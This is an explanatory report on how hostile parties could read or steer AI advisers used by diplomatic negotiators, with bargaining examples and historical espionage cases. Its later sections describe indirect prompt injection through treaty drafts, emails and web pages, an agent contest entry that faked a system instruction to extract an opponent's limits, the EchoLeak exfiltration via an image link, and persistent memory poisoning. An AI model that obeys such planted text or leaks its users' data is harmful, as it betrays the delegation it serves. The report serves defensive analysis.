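# Security of AI negotiation-support systems against hostile parties

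## What do AI tools do for negotiators, and who would attack them?

Diplomats have begun using artificial intelligence (AI), mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT, to prepare for international negotiations. These tools summarise documents, profile the other side's negotiators, draft treaty language and rehearse arguments. In this report, an "AI adviser" is an AI system that helps human negotiators research, analyse, plan or conduct a negotiation but leaves the decisions to them. The term excludes programs that negotiate on their own, although experiments with them provide useful evidence about the underlying models.

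Securing such an adviser is an unusual problem because much of the text it processes comes from people whose interests oppose those of its users, and it also holds information those people want. A hostile party (anyone who gains from corrupting the adviser) might try to read that information, distort the advice, or destroy users' confidence in the adviser. How hard these attacks are depends on what the tools are used for and how they work internally.

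### Four phases of work

A project at Harvard's Belfer Center, an international affairs research institute, has tried to divide the negotiator's job into parts that software could help with. Charlie Posniak, a research fellow there, described four phases at a February 2026 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

Research builds the evidence base. A typical task is writing a counterpart biography, which covers who leads the other delegation, what she has signed before and whom she answers to. Analysis uses that evidence to work out each party's position. Gabriela Ramos, formerly a senior UNESCO official, told the panel about the negotiation of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. It involved 193 countries during the pandemic and drew 55,000 comments, which her team used AI to integrate. She would also have liked a map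 of the countries' positions. At one point she found that Russia and the United Kingdom had the same position, and she called the British to ask whether they were happy about that.

In the strategy stage, negotiators look for a route from a party's preferences to an outcome. For example, they can use a sandbox to try a proposal on a simulated counterpart before making it to the real one. In the execution stage, software can transcribe and translate as people speak in the room. Posniak described the whole process as a cycle, in which what people say in the room is added to the evidence base for the next round of analysis. A false item introduced during research can therefore pass through later stages before anyone acts on it.

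Posniak was wary of handing all this to a chatbot. He argued that a language model's fluent claims about world politics are hard to verify, and that nobody can see why it recommends one treaty text over another. More importantly for security, he added that negotiators lie and mislead for advantage, and that current methods do not cope well with this. The Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft*, which describes the project under its present name, therefore pairs language models with numerical simulators and other tools that do not work in language.

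### Deployed tools, prototypes and claims

The best-documented system in daily use is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. The department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026), a write-up of a sponsored webcast. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government technology and put $18.2 million into the work, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that 62,000 employees use StateChat. The accompanying 98% adoption figure is a share of embassies and other posts, not of staff.

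StateChat handles sensitive but unclassified material, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). A delegation's classified instructions do not belong in it, but there is plenty of unclassified material. The department's personnel produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, and the chatbot can draw on cables, shared files and internal reports, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026). Getting permission to connect it to such sources took about a year of security work.

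The first prototype had no such connections. Testers immediately found that they needed to upload documents and reach the department's own data, according to the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), in a version that its submitter compiled with ChatGPT. This need illustrates much of the security problem, because an AI adviser without access to documents is fairly safe but not very useful, and every connection that makes it useful also exposes it to text written by others.

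The department is now looking at AI agents, which carry out several steps without a person prompting each one. Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, called this an exploration stage in April 2026 and ruled out letting agents make foreign-policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). StateChat is large and growing, but it is a general office tool. Published accounts describe its use for drafting, translation, summaries and searches, and do not tie it to any particular negotiation.

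The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is closer to actual bargaining but further from being used in it. Anyone can open it on the web and drag any of 20 provisions into a draft treaty, including NATO membership for Ukraine and the return of Russia's frozen assets. The program then charts how satisfied Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would each be and how willing to compromise, with a red line marking the level below which each party would probably walk out. The red line is an outsider's estimate of what negotiation theorists call a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept.

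CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes using AI-assisted analysis of published peace proposals to pick the 20 items, but the scores came from people. Policy specialists and individuals close to the talks rated satisfaction and negotiability from 0 to 10 in a survey, and a statistical model handled the disagreements among them. In WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, instead described training a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles. CSIS's own account is more detailed and probably the better guide to the public tool. If that account is right, someone who wanted to skew the chart would target the survey or the scores, and the attack would hardly involve a language model. Jensen also said that the use of AI in foreign-policy decisions was still in its infancy.

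On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said at a Moscow conference that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he described a user showing the model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then asking how the text could better reflect Russia's position and argue for it more strongly. ПРАЙМ's fuller Russian report, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), adds his warning that people must always check the answers. He did not say whether he had used the tool in the talks with Washington over Ukraine, as Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes. His remarks are evidence of how a senior negotiator thinks about the technology, but weak evidence of what the Russian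 side does with it. Anyone who could read the kind of exchange he describes would learn which clauses Moscow wanted to change and how.

Much AI use probably happens outside official systems. Slunkin reports in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) that diplomats already use AI to study counterparts, prepare briefing books, draft bilateral agreements and stress-test arguments, and have had to teach themselves much of this. He quotes Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, who had ChatGPT write his talking points for a 2023 OECD meeting and found them "qualitatively close enough to be scary" when he compared them with the State Department's. Singapore's foreign minister also has an AI assistant, discussed later in connection with hostile documents. Slunkin's bolder ideas, such as a "virtual twin" of the foreign negotiator to practise against, are still proposals.

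### How a language-model adviser produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of learned numbers. A developer sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting them until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The developer then trains it further to answer questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until somebody installs new ones. They contain no list of facts that an official could look through and correct.

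Quirks in a model's training can lead to odd advice. When CSIS researchers prompted a model about "deterrence in the Arctic", they got speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen attributed this to the model connecting "deterrence" with law enforcement and "Arctic" with snow.

A model's built-in knowledge also goes out of date, and switching models can make it older. The State Department removed Anthropic's Claude from StateChat on the president's orders and replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The switch moved the chatbot's built-in knowledge back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to a news story extracted in Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

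A model's answer depends on both its weights and its context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces the answer. The model computes a likely next fragment from that text, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It can use details of this morning's draft treaty only if a person or program has put them into the context.

Retrieval, persistent memory and tools turn a bare model into an adviser. In retrieval, a program searches a database or the web for relevant documents and copies passages from them into the model's context. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used retrieval to summarise key documents on a possible peace in Ukraine. Persistent memory is a set of notes that the adviser stores and rereads in later sessions, so the user does not have to explain the whole negotiation each time. Tools are other programs that the model can call, for instance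 to search the web, run a calculation, transcribe a meeting or send an email.

A simple diagram of the system has the model in a box in the middle and the negotiator on the left. Ordinary software sits between them, assembling the context and passing the answer back. Four smaller boxes on the right represent the document store, the web, the memory and the tools, each with an arrow to that software. The supplier is above the model, with an arrow pointing down to it.

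Suppose a negotiator in fisheries talks asks her AI adviser which parts of the other side's new draft her government could accept. Outsiders have already shaped the model, because its weights depend on text that strangers wrote and choices that the supplier made. The draft she uploads is also outside material, because the other delegation wrote it. The document store looks internal, but the cables in it report what foreign officials said, and the attachments may come straight from them. Anyone can publish the web pages that the adviser reads. Its memory may hold notes it took last week from a document nobody had checked. If the transcription tool is running, whatever the other delegation says aloud also enters the model's context as text.

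The tool also sends information out. The negotiator's question goes to whatever computer runs the model, possibly one owned by the supplier, and a web search sends her search terms to a third party's server.

The model receives everything as one sequence of text. The software can label a passage ("the following comes from the other delegation"), but the label is more text in the same sequence. Nothing in the basic design guarantees that the model will treat the negotiator's question as an instruction and the other delegation's draft only as something to read. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

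### Three aims and five kinds of attacker

Computer-security specialists usually divide security into three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn what information the adviser holds or what its users ask it. Integrity means no unauthorised person has altered its advice. Availability means it works when its users need it.

An attacker might have any of three aims. The first is to read the system's files or its users' questions, which can be as revealing as the files. The second is to steer its advice, so that an honest negotiator enters the talks with a slanted briefing. The third is to make its users unable to rely on it. Taking the system offline on the eve of a summit would do that, but so might a credible rumour that somebody had tampered with it. Spreading a rumour takes no technical skill, and the delegation would then have to choose between distrusting its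 own preparation and ignoring a warning that might be true.

The possible attackers differ mostly in what they can reach before they break into anything:

- The counterpart has the most natural access of all. It hands over drafts and letters that the other side has to read, it publishes speeches that a research tool will fetch, and it talks in the room where the transcription is running.
- A third state has no seat at the table but may care a great deal about the result. It can publish material on the web, and its intelligence service can attempt a conventional intrusion. If the supplier or the data centre falls under its laws, it may also be able to compel cooperation.
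- A spoiler wants the talks to fail. This could be an armed faction, an industry that stands to lose from the deal, or a political rival at home. Its technical access is often no better than any member of the public's, but for discrediting the adviser that may be enough.
- An insider has a valid account. Depending on the permissions, such a person can read colleagues' material, add a document to the shared store, or change a tool that others use. Officials at some American missions already design their own tools inside StateChat, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*, and each such tool is one more thing that somebody has to look after.
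- A supplier may control the weights, the updates, the computers and the logs. StateChat runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, as reported in Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025), and the swap to GPT-4.1 adds OpenAI. This is a point about access and not an accusation against any of them.

They can also work together. A foreign ministry that cannot get at the document store may find an employee who can.

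The supplier's position deserves more attention than it usually gets, because models differ in their advice even when nobody has attacked them. CSIS researchers asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about crises. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation in up to 45%, according to WBHM. These are older models, and the exact figures will have changed. But a delegation that doesn't know what advice its model normally gives will have trouble telling when someone has manipulated it.

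### The public record

The published accounts of StateChat, the CSIS simulator and Dmitriev's remarks contain no confirmed case of a hostile party compromising a diplomatic AI adviser. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The accounts of StateChat come from the department, the fund that paid for it, and reporters covering the department's announcements, none of whom set out to look for break-ins. A foreign ministry that found one would have good reasons to keep quiet, especially during talks. We also can't tell from these accounts whether another ministry has had a confirmed case.

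People close to the field take the possibility seriously. At the Belfer panel, Sam Dawes, a former diplomat who now advises Oxford University's AI governance initiative, asked how to protect such tools against poisoned data and prompt injection. According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, Ramos recommended continually validating the sources and testing the system against what its users know to be true.

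## What does a hostile party gain by reading or steering the adviser?

Most of what a hostile party can gain depends on two numbers, the reservation values of the two sides. A party's reservation value reflects what it would have if the talks failed. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024), a paper about software that bargains on its own, treats this number as unknown to the opponent. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both parties prefer to no deal.

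### Bargaining over a price

Suppose State A wants to lease a port from State B. A would pay up to 100 a year, and B would accept as little as 60. Any price from 60 to 100 produces the same joint gain of 40, so the price only determines how they divide it. Negotiators often divide the gain unevenly, but an even split, at a price of 80, is a useful baseline.

| What happens | Price | A's gain | B's gain |
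|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B learns A's limit and holds out | 95 | 5 | 35 |
| A's adviser puts B's minimum at 80 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| A's adviser puts B's minimum above 100 | no deal | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, B demands 95 because it knows that A would rather pay that than leave. Without that knowledge, the same demand is a gamble. Suppose B thinks A's limit is equally likely to be 70, 80, 90 or 100, and can make one final demand. B's best choices are 80, which A accepts three times in four, and 90, which A accepts half the time. Either gives B an average gain of 15. If B could read the limit first, it would demand exactly that amount, gain 25 on average, and never lose a deal by asking too much. A counterpart who reads A's files therefore takes money from A but may make a breakdown less likely.

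B can't force A to pay just by knowing the limit. A may think B is bluffing, and if A has also learned B's minimum, it can hold out for 65.

Steering, unlike reading, changes A's estimate of the range. In the third row, A believes the range runs from 80 to 100, so it aims for 90 and thinks it is proposing an even split. B has not had to threaten anything, and because the price is comfortably below A's limit, A has no obvious reason to suspect the estimate.

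But if the false minimum goes above 100, A sees no possible deal and walks away, and B loses its share of the 40. B therefore needs a rough idea of A's limit to steer safely, which is a good reason to read the adviser's files before tampering with its advice.

An attacker could also distort A's view of its own fallback. If the adviser makes going without the port look worse than it is, A might think it could pay 130. With B's true minimum of 60, the midpoint would then be 95, which still leaves A slightly ahead. But if the adviser also puts B's minimum at 80, the midpoint is 105, and A signs a lease that leaves it worse off than having no lease, which neither error would cause alone.

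Even a small error in the adviser's estimates can change its recommendation. Florijn and colleagues give an example in which Bo can make one dinner proposal to Ace, and will eat a frozen meal if Ace refuses. Bo values sushi at 0.9, Italian at 0.5 and the frozen meal at 0.2, and thinks Ace would accept sushi with probability 0.2 and Italian with probability 0.4. Sushi is the best proposal, with an expected value of 0.34 against 0.32 for Italian. If the estimated probability that Ace accepts sushi is lowered from 0.2 to 0.15, the expected value of proposing sushi drops to 0.305 and Italian becomes the best proposal. Not every recommendation is this close, so an error of this size won't always be enough.

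### Trading one issue for another

Most treaties cover several issues, so the parties can enlarge the total gain as well as divide it. Suppose A and B are negotiating fishing quotas and port access. Dividing 100 points by how much it values each issue, A gives fishing 70 and ports 30, and B does the reverse. Each gets 50 points if they split both issues evenly, but 70 if A takes all the fishing and B all the port access. The peace between Egypt and Israel was somewhat similar. Egypt got the Sinai back and Israel got Egypt's recognition, as Unredacted's *President Carter Reflects on the Camp David Accords* (2013) recounts.

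B would rarely want to hide this trade from A, because B would lose 20 points too. B would do better to distort its terms. If A's adviser overstates how much B cares about fishing, A may think it has to offer more for the concession, perhaps by leaving B a quarter of the fishing. A then gets 52.5 points and B gets 77.5. A still does better than if they split everything, so the deal goes through.

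A spoiler has no such reason to hold back, because it doesn't share in the joint gain. Suppose each state's fallback is worth 55 points, which the trade easily beats but splitting both issues doesn't. If a spoiler convinces A that B also cares mostly about fishing, and B that A also cares mostly about ports, the two states may never propose the only kind of deal both would sign. The talks would then seem to have failed because of a real conflict of interest.

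This attack is rather fragile. If B proposes the trade anyway, A can see from its own priorities that 70 is more than 55. If A is about to leave because it thinks B's minimum is 110, an offer of 90 from B corrects the mistake. A spoiler would do best when the two sides are barely talking, or when it can also make a good offer look like a trick.

### Japan's fallback position in 1921

The best-known case of one government reading another's reservation value comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the naval powers met to limit their battleships. Japan wanted seven tons of capital ships for every ten that the United States and Britain each had. The Americans and the British wanted to limit Japan to six.

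Herbert Yardley ran a secret American codebreaking office that was reading Japan's telegrams. On 2 December 1921 his staff decoded one that Tokyo had sent on 28 November, authorising the Japanese delegation to accept a ratio of 5-5-3, or six to ten, if the Americans pressed for it. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history published by the US National Security Agency. The history says the story of Yardley's life may be only 80% true because the records are incomplete, but the telegram is identified by number and date.

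It is less clear how much the telegram changed the result. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, thinks the ratio might have emerged anyway, because the United States and Britain both demanded it from strong positions and the New York Times had guessed how far Japan would go. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference between 3.5 and 3 might decide a war. But even if the codebreakers won the half point, the advantage didn't last long, because Congress then declined to pay for the ships the treaty allowed and the US Navy slid towards a strength of four against Britain's five and Japan's three.

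In 1930–31 the public learned about the codebreaking in Washington and the British and American pressure on Tokyo during a later naval conference. Ferris argues that this publicity discredited the agreements in Japan, along with the Japanese liberals who had made them.

### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for about $5.75 million. The company sold to more than 120 countries over its history, supplying secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. The NSA had found a way to design circuits whose output looked random but repeated soon enough for NSA computers to find the pattern, which could cut codebreaking from months to seconds. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, according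 to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation.

Crypto AG's customers bought the machines that exposed their communications. Two intelligence services thought owning the company was worth the money and decades of trouble. Whether the supplier of an AI model could do something similar is a separate technical question.

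In September 1978, while President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, the machines also let American analysts read Egypt's messages to its Arab allies. Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* reports that the CIA's own historians called this access "priceless". Two years later, the machines let the United States read Algeria's messages while Algeria mediated between Washington and Tehran over the American embassy hostages. A mediator is an attractive target because both sides confide in it, and the same would apply to a mediator's AI adviser.

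The ownership and the codebreaking are well documented. Reporters read a 96-page CIA history and a German oral history, although their source let them publish only excerpts. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were real. But the Washington Post's reporters noted that the histories reflect the views of the people who ran the operation, so "priceless" is those people's assessment of their own work.

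None of these accounts links a decoded message to a particular clause. Martha Neff Kessler, a CIA officer for 30 years, told an audience at the Carter Center that CIA-collected material made up 10 to 15% of her daily reading but was the most critical part, according to Washington Monthly. The rest came from NSA reports and open sources. In 1988 Carter said he found it hard to see a direct link between the Camp David accords and the later peace treaty, according to Unredacted. Reading Egypt's messages probably helped him mediate, but nobody has shown that Egypt got worse terms because of it.

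### Timor-Leste's cabinet offices

In 2004, Australian intelligence officers allegedly bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet offices while the two countries were negotiating over the oil and gas under the sea between them. A cabinet discussing its strategy is likely to mention what it would settle for, which the other side would want to know.

The resulting treaty of 2006 split the revenue from the Greater Sunrise field evenly and set no permanent border. Timor-Leste had long argued for a border halfway between the two countries, which would have put most of the field on its side. Pearls and Irritations' *'Matter of death and life'* (2015), a repost of an Australian television report, puts the treaty's value at an estimated $40 billion.

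In April 2013 Timor-Leste began arbitration to have the treaty declared invalid, arguing that Australia had spied and so had not negotiated in good faith. The evidence of Witness K, a former Australian intelligence officer, was central to its case, according to CDPP (2023), a document from Australia's federal prosecutors. His affidavit, quoted in Michael West Media's *Rex Patrick on Australia's East Timor spying*, described how the cabinet room was bugged on the Australian authorities' instructions. That December, Australian agents raided the office of Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and Australia then asked the tribunal to exclude Witness K's evidence. In a speech to the Australian parliament, *The bugging of East Timor cabinet rooms*, Wilkie (2018) stated the bugging as fact and reported that the government was prosecuting Witness K and Collaery.

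Australia's efforts to suppress the evidence make the allegation more believable. But we don't know what the listeners heard, so we can't say how much it affected the terms. Australia was the much stronger party and might have got an even split without any microphones.

The exposure of the spying had clearer effects. La'o Hamutuk (2020), a research and campaigning institute in Dili, calls the 2013 revelation a key turning point towards the boundary treaty the two countries signed in 2018. The institute is on Timor-Leste's side, and it is hard to isolate a single cause in a dispute that lasted decades. If the institute is right, the spying may have helped bring about the permanent boundary that Australia had long resisted.

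### What reading an AI adviser would add

Yardley's office and the Crypto operation could intercept only what someone transmitted. Hughes settled the American position in Washington before the 1921 conference and did not send it by cable. British codebreakers could read the main American codes, but according to Ferris they learned little about American policy, and Hughes's opening proposal surprised the British delegation. A ministry that works out its position with an AI adviser today might leave a written record of the whole discussion, including the fallbacks it considered and the arguments it found weak.

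Ferris also points out that the host of a conference can help its codebreakers by surprising the other delegations, who then have to cable home for instructions. A counterpart that could read a delegation's AI queries might similarly introduce an unexpected draft to see which clauses the delegation asks about first.

These advantages do not guarantee a deal, because reading the other side's limit does not create a bargaining range where none exists. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, Britain was reading all the major American and Japanese codes, and the talks still collapsed. Britain wanted to have as many cruisers as the United States, but at a number no American government would pay for, so in terms of the port example there was no bargaining range.

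### The thinner record on steering

All three cases are about reading. The closest to steering is the London Naval Conference of 1930, where British codebreakers read the telegrams of every other delegation. The United States at first insisted on twenty-one heavy cruisers and later offered to settle for eighteen, while Japan wanted 70% of the American strength. Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, devised a compromise that gave the Americans the right to eighteen but delayed the start of three until the treaty was about to expire. He secretly suggested that the Japanese fall back on it if they reached deadlock. He could then read what each delegation cabled home about his conversations and adjust his pressure. According to Ferris, the Americans never suspected his role.

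This is a good example of how reading helps someone steer. But Craigie wasn't feeding anyone false information, and Ferris thinks the compromise probably served Japan's interests as well as Britain's. He also thinks Craigie might have managed it without the codebreakers, though with much more difficulty. Later in the conference, partly because of the intercepts, British and American diplomats pressed the government in Tokyo to overrule its admirals. The pressure annoyed the Japanese politicians who already agreed with the diplomats, and Ferris doubts that it changed anything else.

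Famous stories of deception also need checking. The Trust was a Soviet operation that used a fake anti-Bolshevik underground to fool foreign intelligence services. In an essay in the same volume, subtitled "The Myth of Soviet Deception of British Intelligence in Russia", Ferris accepts that the Trust had some successes, but not that it deceived British intelligence.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that steering is rare. A government may learn that it lost a secret when a codebreaker publishes his memoirs, as Yardley did, but a government that was successfully steered thinks it made its own decision and may never look for another explanation. Still, we can't estimate from the historical record how often steering works or how much it is worth. The figures of 90 and 105 in the port example only show what would follow if steering worked.

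The 1930 conference also had a would-be spoiler, a French diplomat in Tokyo named Doubler. He urged Japan to take positions on submarines that might have wrecked the talks. He told the foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, that Britain and the United States were exploiting Japan's financial weakness, and that French lenders would no doubt help if Japan stood firm. In effect, he was trying to make Japan's fallback look better so that Japan would reject the deal. He failed. Shidehara had a low opinion of him and suspected, correctly, that he was acting without instructions from Paris.

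Shidehara could discount the argument because he knew who was making it. If the same claim about French loans had appeared in an AI-written briefing without a source, he might have taken it more seriously.

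## Can a document from the other side take control of the adviser?

A language model is worse placed than Shidehara was, because it can't reliably tell who wrote each part of its context. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the planted instruction arrives inside a document, message or web page. This kind matters most to a delegation, because delegations exchange so many documents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software flaws, puts prompt injection first among its 2025 risks for language-model applications, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*.

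### From a draft treaty to a wrong answer

In the earlier fisheries example, the adviser's context now contains the other delegation's draft, along with the negotiator's question and the developer's standing instructions. The draft could include a one-sentence instruction to any AI system that reads it on how to describe the fishing quotas.

An instruction in the other side's document can work even when the software has no fault. The model follows instructions because its developer trained it to, and it recognises them by their wording and position. Developers also train models to give the standing instructions and the user priority over the contents of a document. This helps, but it is a learned tendency and can fail on wording that the training didn't cover. A language model has no equivalent of the fixed rule that a database program can use to keep commands and data apart.

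The negotiator may never see a sentence planted to control the adviser. Extraction software often picks up white type on a white background, old comments and hidden fields, which a person wouldn't notice on the page. The attacker could also leave the sentence in plain sight deep in a long annex, since people use AI advisers partly so that they don't have to read such material themselves.

If the model follows the document's instructions, its summary might describe a new quota formula as a continuation of existing practice. It might also leave out a clause that lets the other side suspend port access at 30 days' notice. I expect the omission to be harder to catch, because a reader can at least see a false statement and question it.

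Disclosure takes an extra step because the adviser's answer goes to the negotiator. An instruction to reveal her fallback position would only show it to her. The attacker needs the adviser to put the information where outsiders can see it, such as in an email, the search terms of a web query, or a draft reply that she sends without reading closely.

Emails and web pages work the same way but reach the model by other routes. If the adviser can search the mailbox, nobody has to upload an email, because retrieval will fetch it whenever it looks relevant to a question. A spoiler could also publish a web page about the talks, without sending it to anyone, and wait for somebody's research tool to find it.

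These attacks have practical limits. The attacker usually can't see the adviser's answer, and so doesn't know whether the injection worked. A delegation's lawyers will also read a ten-page draft themselves, and would probably notice a false summary within hours. This second limit doesn't apply to the 55,000 comments on UNESCO's AI recommendation, because nobody was going to check each one against the summary.

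Removing anything that looks like an instruction before the model sees it would also remove legitimate text. Working material is full of instructions, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, and a treaty is an extreme example. Nearly every article tells somebody what they shall do, so the filter would delete most of the treaty. It would also delete ordinary requests in the covering letter, which may ask the recipient to read Annex II before Article 5.

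### What happened when AI agents bargained with each other

The clearest evidence that an injection can extract a bargaining position comes from agents that negotiated on their own rather than advising a human. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2025 competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then bargained in pairs over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

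An early draft of the paper reported 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The current version has 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations.

One entry, "Inject+Voss", opened with an injection, a message that imitated an instruction from the system running the negotiation and got the opponent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make. The agent then used a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss. Whenever the opponent proposed something worse than the offers it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. This is the second row of the port example, where B learns A's limit and holds out.

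The early draft ranked Inject+Voss first among all the agents at claiming value and in the bottom 4th percentile for opponent satisfaction. The current version describes it as one of the best at claiming value and places it in the bottom 12th percentile for satisfaction. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the published paper, also describes it as a high performer rather than the top one.

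An adviser differs from the agents in the competition mainly in where its output goes. Whatever an agent wrote in the competition went straight to its opponent, so persuading it to reveal information was enough. An adviser writes to its own side, so a counterpart who tried the same trick in a draft treaty would still need a way to get the answer back.

A person in the conversation would also make some difference. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes Walsh as saying that humans would likely recognise such a request as inappropriate. That protects a negotiator who receives the request herself, but does much less for one whose adviser reads it in the middle of a long file and shows her only the summary.

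We also can't assume that injection attacks would succeed as often against the best model a foreign ministry could buy as they do against GPT-4o-mini, which is a small model. Microsoft Research found that GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, which it classes as smaller models, were significantly vulnerable to injection in a simulated marketplace.

I wouldn't read much into the low satisfaction scores either. AI agents gave the ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such ratings correlate with human ones (r = 0.576), but each pairing was a single encounter with no reputation at stake. We can't tell from the scores whether a human delegation would notice that its adviser had leaked something, or how it would respond.

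The competition shows that the attack can work without access to the opponents' computers. The entrant only needed to be able to send them messages, but did have relevant experience, and reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations. Entries could also succeed without injection. In the early draft, the best all-round entry prepared carefully before each negotiation, included safeguards to keep opponents from seeing its strategy, and reached the 93rd percentile for claiming value.

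### Three conditions for stealing data

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together make it easy to steal data from an AI system: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but it doesn't protect the advice itself, because an adviser that can't send information out can still give its user a corrupted summary.

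Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Word and Teams, met all three conditions. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. The email's text led Copilot to write material from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the material to the attacker.

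Microsoft had defences along this path, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the researchers got round them. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore a research demonstration, not a known theft, but its target was a product that large organisations were already using. It also shows that an outward channel is easy to miss, because few people would think of displaying a picture as a way to send a message.

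Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, published the design of his own AI system in 2026, which gives us a rare chance to apply the three conditions to a system a diplomat uses. Raja Mohan reports in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* that Balakrishnan calls it an invaluable research assistant and says he doesn't dare switch it off. The system, which Balakrishnan describes in *NanoClaw*, is open-source software that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and uses Anthropic's Claude as its model.

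His description covers each condition fairly directly:

| Condition | What the assistant has |
|---|---|
| Private data | A knowledge base with personal and "policy-sensitive" content |
| Content from others | WhatsApp messages, Gmail, and web articles that he saves from his phone |
| A way out | Sending Gmail and chat messages |

The same would be true of almost any assistant that handles someone's email, and there is no sign that anybody has compromised this one.

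Balakrishnan also describes several protections. Each chat group gets its own container, a sealed-off environment with separate files, memory and Claude session, so the assistant in one group can't read another group's messages. The containers never hold the passwords for outside services, because a separate program adds the passwords to each request as it leaves. It would therefore be hard to use an injected instruction to steal those passwords or reach another group's private memory.

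But containers can't separate text within the same context. If a hostile article and a private note are both relevant to a question, the model receives them together, in a container that may have permission to send messages. The list of approved senders has a similar gap in the looser of its two settings. Messages from people not on the list can't trigger the assistant, but the software keeps them as context, so a stranger's text may be present when an approved person asks the next question. The stricter setting discards those messages.

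In April 2026 a commenter called danbri asked on the same page whether the protection against prompt injection was sufficient. Balakrishnan had explained that the software strictly validates folder names, and danbri pointed out that a name could pass the check and still do harm if a model with access to tools read it. The risk depends heavily on whether the assistant can send an email without Balakrishnan's approval, which he doesn't say. If he reads every outgoing message first, it is much harder for an attacker to use the assistant to send information out.

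### How one planted note can last

Without memory, an injected document stops mattering once it leaves the context. Persistent memory changes this.

Suppose the fisheries negotiator asks her adviser on Monday to summarise an article about the talks. Text in the article leads the adviser to save a note saying that her government has dropped its demand for inspectors on board. The note would remain even if she deleted the article. On Friday she opens a new session and asks for a strategy, and the software adds the note to the context because it is relevant. The article is no longer in the context, so the note looks like something the adviser learned from her. The note doesn't need to contain an instruction, because a false fact in the adviser's own records is enough to mislead it.

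*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. Injected content can survive in stored sessions and affect later work, including work for other users or on other messaging channels. The attack needs certain conditions, such as memory shared between sessions, weak isolation between them, or a later question that retrieves the planted material. The paper analyses a design and doesn't report a real case.

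Balakrishnan's assistant stores what it learns as short, self-contained statements. It searches them at every request and automatically gives the model the relevant ones, so the model doesn't have to look anything up. A false statement would be supplied in the same way. Balakrishnan lists the fields of each entry as its content, category, importance, tags, time and links to other entries. There is no separate field for the source, although a tag or link could record it. He does keep the original articles and transcripts unaltered, and the system compiles its facts into readable pages that a person can correct, so someone who suspected an entry would have a way to trace it.

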